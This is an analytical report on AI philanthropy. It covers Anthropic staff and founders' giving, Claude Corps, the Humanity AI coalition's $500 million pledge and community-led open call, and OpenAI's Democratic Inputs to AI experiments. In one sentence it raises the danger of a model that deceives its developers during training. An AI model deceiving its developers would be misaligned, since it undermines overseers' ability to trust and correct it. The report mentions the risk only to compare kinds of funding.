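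Claude Corps pays people early in their careers to help nonprofits use AI. At least 400 host organizations will each get $10,000 and free credits for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Fortune (2026). The cash for 400 hosts would total $4 million, less than 3 percent of the budget, so the charities will benefit mostly from the fellows' labor. The program ties its help to Anthropic's products much more closely than the People-First AI Fund ties its help to OpenAI's. A nonprofit that builds its casework around Claude may have to pay for it when the credits run out.

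The Bay Area money goes through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation and will last through 2027. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and other local causes. The foundation belongs to the coalition that criticized OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI can now point out that the foundation manages money from a competitor.

Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, though this was political spending rather than charity.

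### How charities are preparing

GiveDirectly has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. People need a mobile phone to receive its payments, so it found investment for a supply chain that can deliver many more phones, at about $15 each. This is a sensible way to prepare for uncertain funding, because the phones will be useful even if donations are smaller than expected.

The Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects a good deal of new support for animal causes. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, has met a couple of Anthropic employees. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in July that his organization might grow a lot, but that he did not expect it to dominate and saw plenty of room for others.

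Financial advisers have also been seeking Anthropic's staff as clients. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from a wealth management firm, prompts readers to consider when they can sell their shares, how much of their wealth depends on Anthropic and whether they can get donations matched. Wealth managers commonly charge a percentage of the assets they manage, so they have little financial reason to encourage clients to give sooner.

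Finding good uses for the money may take longer than raising it. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A charity that hires in expectation of Anthropic money could be left without that funding, like the groups that hired on the FTX Future Fund's promises.

### Money for neglected risks

The amounts are far larger than existing spending on AI safety. If the founders gave 1 percent of their pledged shares to AI safety in a single year, the field would get about $1.2 billion, twice what Manifund counted from all donors in 2025.

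Nothing commits the founders to that cause. Amodei's public case for giving is mostly about inequality, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children. Many employees seem more likely to follow effective altruism. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects AI listings to bring the movement a great deal of money, but the movement also supports global health and animal welfare. Even a small share of the total could make AI safety funding grow faster than the field can find good projects.

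About 2,600 employees take part in the match, so their giving should be more varied than that of one foundation's board. A researcher turned down by one employee can ask another. But the donors work in the same place and hear many of the same arguments. They may all like interpretability research, for example, and overlook a critic who thinks Anthropic should not be building such powerful models.

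Their money also depends on Anthropic's share price. Shorb told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A charity with 50 donors from Anthropic still runs a similar risk if most of their wealth is in the company's shares, because a crash would hit nearly all 50 at once. Such charities should count those donors as one when they plan their reserves.

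### Disclosure and criticism

Outsiders will find it hard to trace these donations. A donor-advised fund's sponsor publishes the grants it makes but does not have to say which donor recommended each one, so a safety group could receive most of its budget from Anthropic employees without any public record of it. A founder who gave through a private foundation would have to disclose more, because private foundations list their grants and large donors in public tax returns.

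Individual donors also have no duty to consult anyone, whereas OpenAI's commission at least held a public consultation. Anthropic has yet to say how it will govern the Public Benefit Fund, so it could still give outsiders real influence over it. The founders' pledge is much larger, and the seven of them can choose whether to consult anyone about it.

The most serious problem for AI safety groups is that these gifts could discourage criticism of Anthropic, since some of the groups test its models or campaign for laws that would restrict it. Employees can't punish a group as effectively as a single large funder could, and some probably want their employer to face tough scrutiny. But a group that hopes for gifts from hundreds of them has a reason to avoid calling the company reckless, especially if the gifts would be shares whose value a harsh report might lower.

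Donors could remove much of this pressure. They could tell their fund's sponsor to sell the shares immediately, so that a report could no longer affect the size of the next grant. For work that assesses Anthropic, they could also give through an independent fund, as the OpenAI Foundation could for its evaluators.

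## Humanity AI and grants shaped by communities

Ten US foundations formed Humanity AI in October 2025 to give people affected by AI more power over how companies and governments build and use it. They pledged $500 million over five years, somewhat less than donors gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. Their first open call, worth $10 million, funds only projects that communities lead, though communities do not appear to have a vote on which projects win.

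### The coalition and its money

The members are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, and David and Lucile Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. Most of their money comes from older fortunes, such as Ford's in cars and MacArthur's in insurance, or from earlier technology companies such as eBay and Hewlett-Packard. Mozilla is a partial exception because Google, a leading AI developer, has long supplied most of the Mozilla group's income by paying to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser.

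The Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair the coalition, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Members make some grants separately, with input from the group, and others jointly from a pooled fund, as Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI* reports. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, runs the pooled fund. Cheddar's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence* adds that every member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

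| Money | Amount | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The ten members' commitment for five years | $500 million | Pledged |
| MacArthur's own grants, February 2026 | $10 million | Approved |
| First grants from the pooled fund, May 2026 | $8 million | Approved |
| Open call, September 2026 | $10 million | Set aside, with no winners announced |

Humanity AI's first pooled grants, announced as worth more than $18 million, included $10 million for the open call, which had not yet begun. According to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the rest included $500,000 for each of ten organizations and $3 million for AI Civics, a program that will start by bringing people together in libraries to discuss how communities can influence AI.

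The ten include TechEquity, a critic of the OpenAI Foundation, and the AI Now Institute, which works to hold AI companies accountable. AI Now also received $2 million directly from MacArthur for work on national security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

The amounts listed below the pledge in the table total less than 6 percent of it. If the ten members were granting the money at an even pace, they would have granted more than $100 million by December 2026. Other members' separate grants probably account for some of the difference, but it is hard to tell how much.

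The pledge may not increase the foundations' total giving either. Ford has a $16 billion endowment and MacArthur has $9 billion in assets, so the 5 percent rule would require those two alone to spend roughly $1.25 billion a year. The coalition could find its $100 million a year by cutting programs unrelated to AI.

### Power over AI

Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* gives the clearest statement of the coalition's view of the problem, arguing that the communities most affected by AI should have the greatest say in its future. Katy Knight, who runs the endowment, calls AI's future a democratic challenge rather than a technical problem for engineers. The coalition also cites a Pew survey in which 55 percent of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

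Funders focused on catastrophe mostly worry that nobody will be able to control advanced AI, while Humanity AI is concerned with who will control it. Suppose a warehouse installs an AI system that does exactly what the managers want, including timing workers' toilet breaks. The managers can switch the system off, so a funder concerned only with loss of control would have nothing to fix. Humanity AI would still see a problem, because the workers can't switch it off.

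The coalition also uses the word "security" differently from funders of catastrophe research. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* illustrates it with driverless cars and automated loan decisions, while those funders would be more likely to mention engineered pandemics.

The two concerns overlap. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions have less need to serve them, so people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden disaster. If that is right, giving workers and citizens power over AI now would reduce a long-term risk. But a union contract would do little about a model that deceives its developers during training, and none of the first pooled grants appears to be for technical research on that danger.

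### What the open call pays for

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invited organizations, partnerships and individuals in the United States to propose work with US communities. The call was open from September 10 to October 21, 2026 (Humanity AI, 2026). The lead organization needed 501(c)(3) status, and individuals needed a charity with that status to receive the money on their behalf.

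Grants can last up to three years and range from $75,000 to $1 million, so $10 million could fund between 10 and 133 projects. Humanity AI will pay upfront where feasible, which helps small groups that have no savings.

The call covers three of the coalition's areas and has a preference about who leads the work in each:

- education, especially work led by students and educators
- labor and the economy, especially work led by workers and their organizations
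- humanities, arts and culture, especially work led by artists, writers, scholars and others in those fields

A project counts as community-led if the people most affected by AI set its goals and direct the work. Humanity AI wants communities "setting the agenda, not just informing it". For example, teachers could hold an assembly to write AI rules for their schools. A university could not get a grant merely to study how AI affects teachers, because the call excludes projects that are mainly research and do not advance community leadership.

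The call also excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools or promote particular products, whereas the first round of OpenAI's People-First AI Fund made AI literacy a priority. Humanity AI will pay for projects that use no AI and for campaigns against it, such as workers' challenges to AI surveillance. Cities Deliver, by contrast, funds only projects that use generative AI.

Projects that depend on an AI model get priority if they use an open one. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and open-source developers also publish code that others can change. A theater that builds its archive around such a model can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. But the best closed models are more capable, and a small theater may not have anyone who can run a model.

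The preference for open models also divides funders. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it, and users may be able to remove its safeguards. A funder worried about engineered pandemics might therefore want the most capable models to stay closed, while Humanity AI wants communities to depend less on the companies that own the models. Humanity AI's argument is stronger for the less capable models that most of these projects need.

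### Who decides, and how much consultation that is

Lever for Change, a nonprofit affiliate of the MacArthur Foundation, hosts the applications. The foundation describes Lever for Change's usual review process as "expert-led". The call's eligibility rules require communities to lead the projects but give them no part in choosing the winners. As of early December, Humanity AI does not appear to have announced any winners.

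Funders use "involving communities" to describe giving communities very different amounts of power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes levels for judging how democratic AI governance is, cites a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. The scale runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them to decide. The table adapts the idea to grantmaking.

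| Degree | What people outside the funder can do | Who makes the final choice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Send in their views | The funder | The OpenAI Foundation's request for accounts of how AI affects people's work |
| Advisory panel | Discuss the options and make recommendations | The funder, which may ignore them | OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission |
| Shared decision | Vote alongside the funder's staff or board | Both | A grant committee with half its seats reserved for tenants |
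| Delegated decision | Choose the grants within a fixed budget | The community | Residents voting on how to spend a neighborhood fund |

Humanity AI's call ranks differently on this scale for decisions within projects and for the choice of projects. Within each project, the community is supposed to make the decisions, which is the highest degree. On the choice of projects, the eligibility rules fall below the lowest degree, because applicants are not asked which grants the funder should make. The foundations also chose the three subject areas. The call would rank higher if the reviewers include teachers and artists, and it would be participatory grantmaking if those reviewers had binding votes.

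OpenAI's People-First AI Fund gives unrestricted grants, whereas Humanity AI's applicants have to propose a particular project. The fund also doesn't require recipients to show that people affected by AI lead them. A tenants' group that already knows what it needs might prefer OpenAI's terms, while people whom established charities tend to overlook have more to gain from Humanity AI's.

### OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI

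OpenAI had already paid for experiments in public decision-making. In May 2023 its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). The grants concerned how models should behave rather than how a foundation should spend its money, but both require turning many people's opinions into one decision.

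Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied for the grants. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a committee of employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winning teams, whose members came from 12 countries. OpenAI wanted methods that could scale to very large numbers of people online, and each experiment had to involve at least 500 participants.

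One team developed a process called Collective Dialogues. Participants wrote opinions on a question, such as how an AI assistant should respond to requests for medical advice, and voted on one another's. Software identified opinions that had support across different groups, and AI helped turn them into draft rules. Experts and members of the public revised the draft before a final vote. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) tested the process on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Between 75 and 81 percent of participants supported the final rules, as did at least 70 percent of every age, religious, racial and political group the team measured.

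The Meaning Alignment Institute used a chatbot to identify the values behind people's opinions. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, describe a participant who, when considering how ChatGPT should discuss abortion, wrote that a pregnant woman should get help from someone who would not push her toward any choice. The chatbot suggested that the underlying value was helping people make decisions that reflect their own needs, and asked for a personal story. It summarized such conversations in short "value cards", which other participants voted on.

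The teams reported that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single vote may be a poor guide to what people want. Some teams found that the participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and so more likely to approve of what models do. The Philippine news organization Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked badly in major Filipino languages. But two teams found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI.

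In January 2024 OpenAI announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models and test the grant teams' prototypes. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and had made some changes in response. Those changes are hard to trace to any of the ten prototypes. OpenAI also kept the final say throughout, so the program only let the public comment, however sophisticated the voting was.

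Moats and Ganguly argue that participation should not happen only through AI companies. They point out that most of the ten projects assumed a single general-purpose model for everyone and looked for abstract principles on which people could agree. The Ubuntu-AI team instead worked with African artists on an image generator that could trace each output to the artists whose work it used, so they could be credited and paid. Humanity AI's call could support such projects in the United States, since it lets communities decide what to build and whether to build anything.

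### What happens when communities allocate money

There is little good evidence on whether participatory grantmaking by foundations gets better results. Most studies describe individual funds or survey the people who run them, so they cannot show what would have happened if staff had chosen the grants. The best evidence comes from participatory programs that spend public money.

Many cities in Brazil let residents help decide how to spend part of the municipal budget. Gonçalves (2014) found in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* that these cities spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, in line with what residents wanted, and that infant mortality fell. But the cities chose to adopt the system, so they may have differed from others in ways that also reduced infant mortality.

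Randomized experiments are more reliable, but their results are less impressive. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages, some of which chose development projects by direct vote and others at meetings of representatives. Voting made villagers much more satisfied with the outcome but had much less effect on which projects were chosen. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) tested a program in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants and required women and other marginalized people to take part in decisions. The program improved local facilities and economic conditions in the short run but had no lasting effect on who took part in village decisions.

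These studies suggest that a vote makes people more satisfied with a decision, and sometimes changes it. They are much weaker evidence that communities choose more effective projects than experts do. The results may also not apply well to AI. A villager knows whether the well is broken, but a teacher may not know whether a proposed test of a tutoring model is technically sound. The teacher does know whether the project would solve a real problem in the classroom, so there is good reason to have both teachers and technical experts review it.

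Humanity AI could produce better evidence cheaply by randomly dividing its qualified applicants into two groups, letting experts choose the winners in one and a community panel in the other, and comparing the projects three years later. With only a few dozen grants, it would be hard to tell which group's projects achieved more, but differences in who received the money would be visible immediately.

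### Whether participation is too slow

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* is good evidence against the objection that AI changes too quickly for funders to wait for the public. The process it describes took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Humanity AI held no public vote, yet it took seven months to announce its first pooled grants and eleven to open its call.

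Choosing grants takes longer than voting on a few rules because someone has to read the applications. If 12 community members each spent half an hour on each of 50 shortlisted proposals, they would work 300 hours in total. Paying them $50 an hour would cost $15,000, or 0.15 percent of a $10 million budget. They could finish in a few weeks while staff checked the applicants' finances. This would be too slow for emergency grants, but those are rare in this field.

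### Whether the loudest groups win

A more serious objection is that organized or confident people will dominate. Moats and Ganguly note that focus groups and citizens' assemblies tend to favor people who take part often or speak loudest. British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s required particular kinds of evidence, which sidelined activists who wanted to argue about economics instead of safety.

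Better voting methods can reduce the problem. If 600 Democrats and 400 Republicans vote, a proposal supported by 95 percent of the Democrats and 30 percent of the Republicans has 69 percent support overall. It would beat a proposal supported by 66 percent of each party in a simple count. But the second proposal would win if proposals were ranked by their support in the group that likes them least, because 66 percent is more than 30. Collective Dialogues used a ranking based on this general idea, so the larger party could not win simply by voting together.

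Such a method cannot help people who never take part. Those who distrust AI may refuse to talk to a chatbot about it, and they are some of the people Humanity AI most wants to hear from. A human moderator and payment for participants' time would probably help them more than a better formula.

Humanity AI's own rules also give well-organized groups an advantage. A union has staff who can write an application, while gig workers without a union must first find each other and then find a charity willing to accept the grant for them. The union may also claim to speak for workers who never joined it. Humanity AI should ask applicants how they chose their leaders and whether the people affected can replace those leaders.

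Expert panels also have favorites. AI Now and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists who report on AI, each won money from both MacArthur and the pooled fund within a few months. Both may well have deserved it, but foundation staff, too, need to guard against favoring the most vocal groups.

### People without a seat

Humanity AI's call is only for work with US communities. A Kenyan who labels training data for an American AI company is affected by AI, but cannot lead one of these projects. Humanity AI could have chosen a wider call, since Democratic Inputs accepted applications from 113 countries.

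Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), another $10 million call, closed two days after Humanity AI's and is aimed at some of the countries left out. It seeks projects on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, for example by evaluating models independently or checking whether countries keep agreements. The call is for researchers, writers, builders and conveners, and applicants don't have to represent the people AI affects. It also focuses on democratic countries with some influence over AI, so the Kenyan worker might not gain much from it either.

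Future people are even harder to include, because nobody can ask them what they want. A funder could appoint someone to speak for them, as Wales has done since 2016 with its commissioner for future generations. The appointee would at least force a panel to discuss lasting harm before it voted. But future people could never correct or dismiss the appointee, who would therefore be guessing at their wishes, as donors do now.

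People often care about what happens after their deaths, so a community panel would not necessarily neglect the future. The larger obstacle is that the panel could choose only from the three areas in Humanity AI's call. The foundations settled on those areas before any community applied, and none is directly about preventing a permanent catastrophe.
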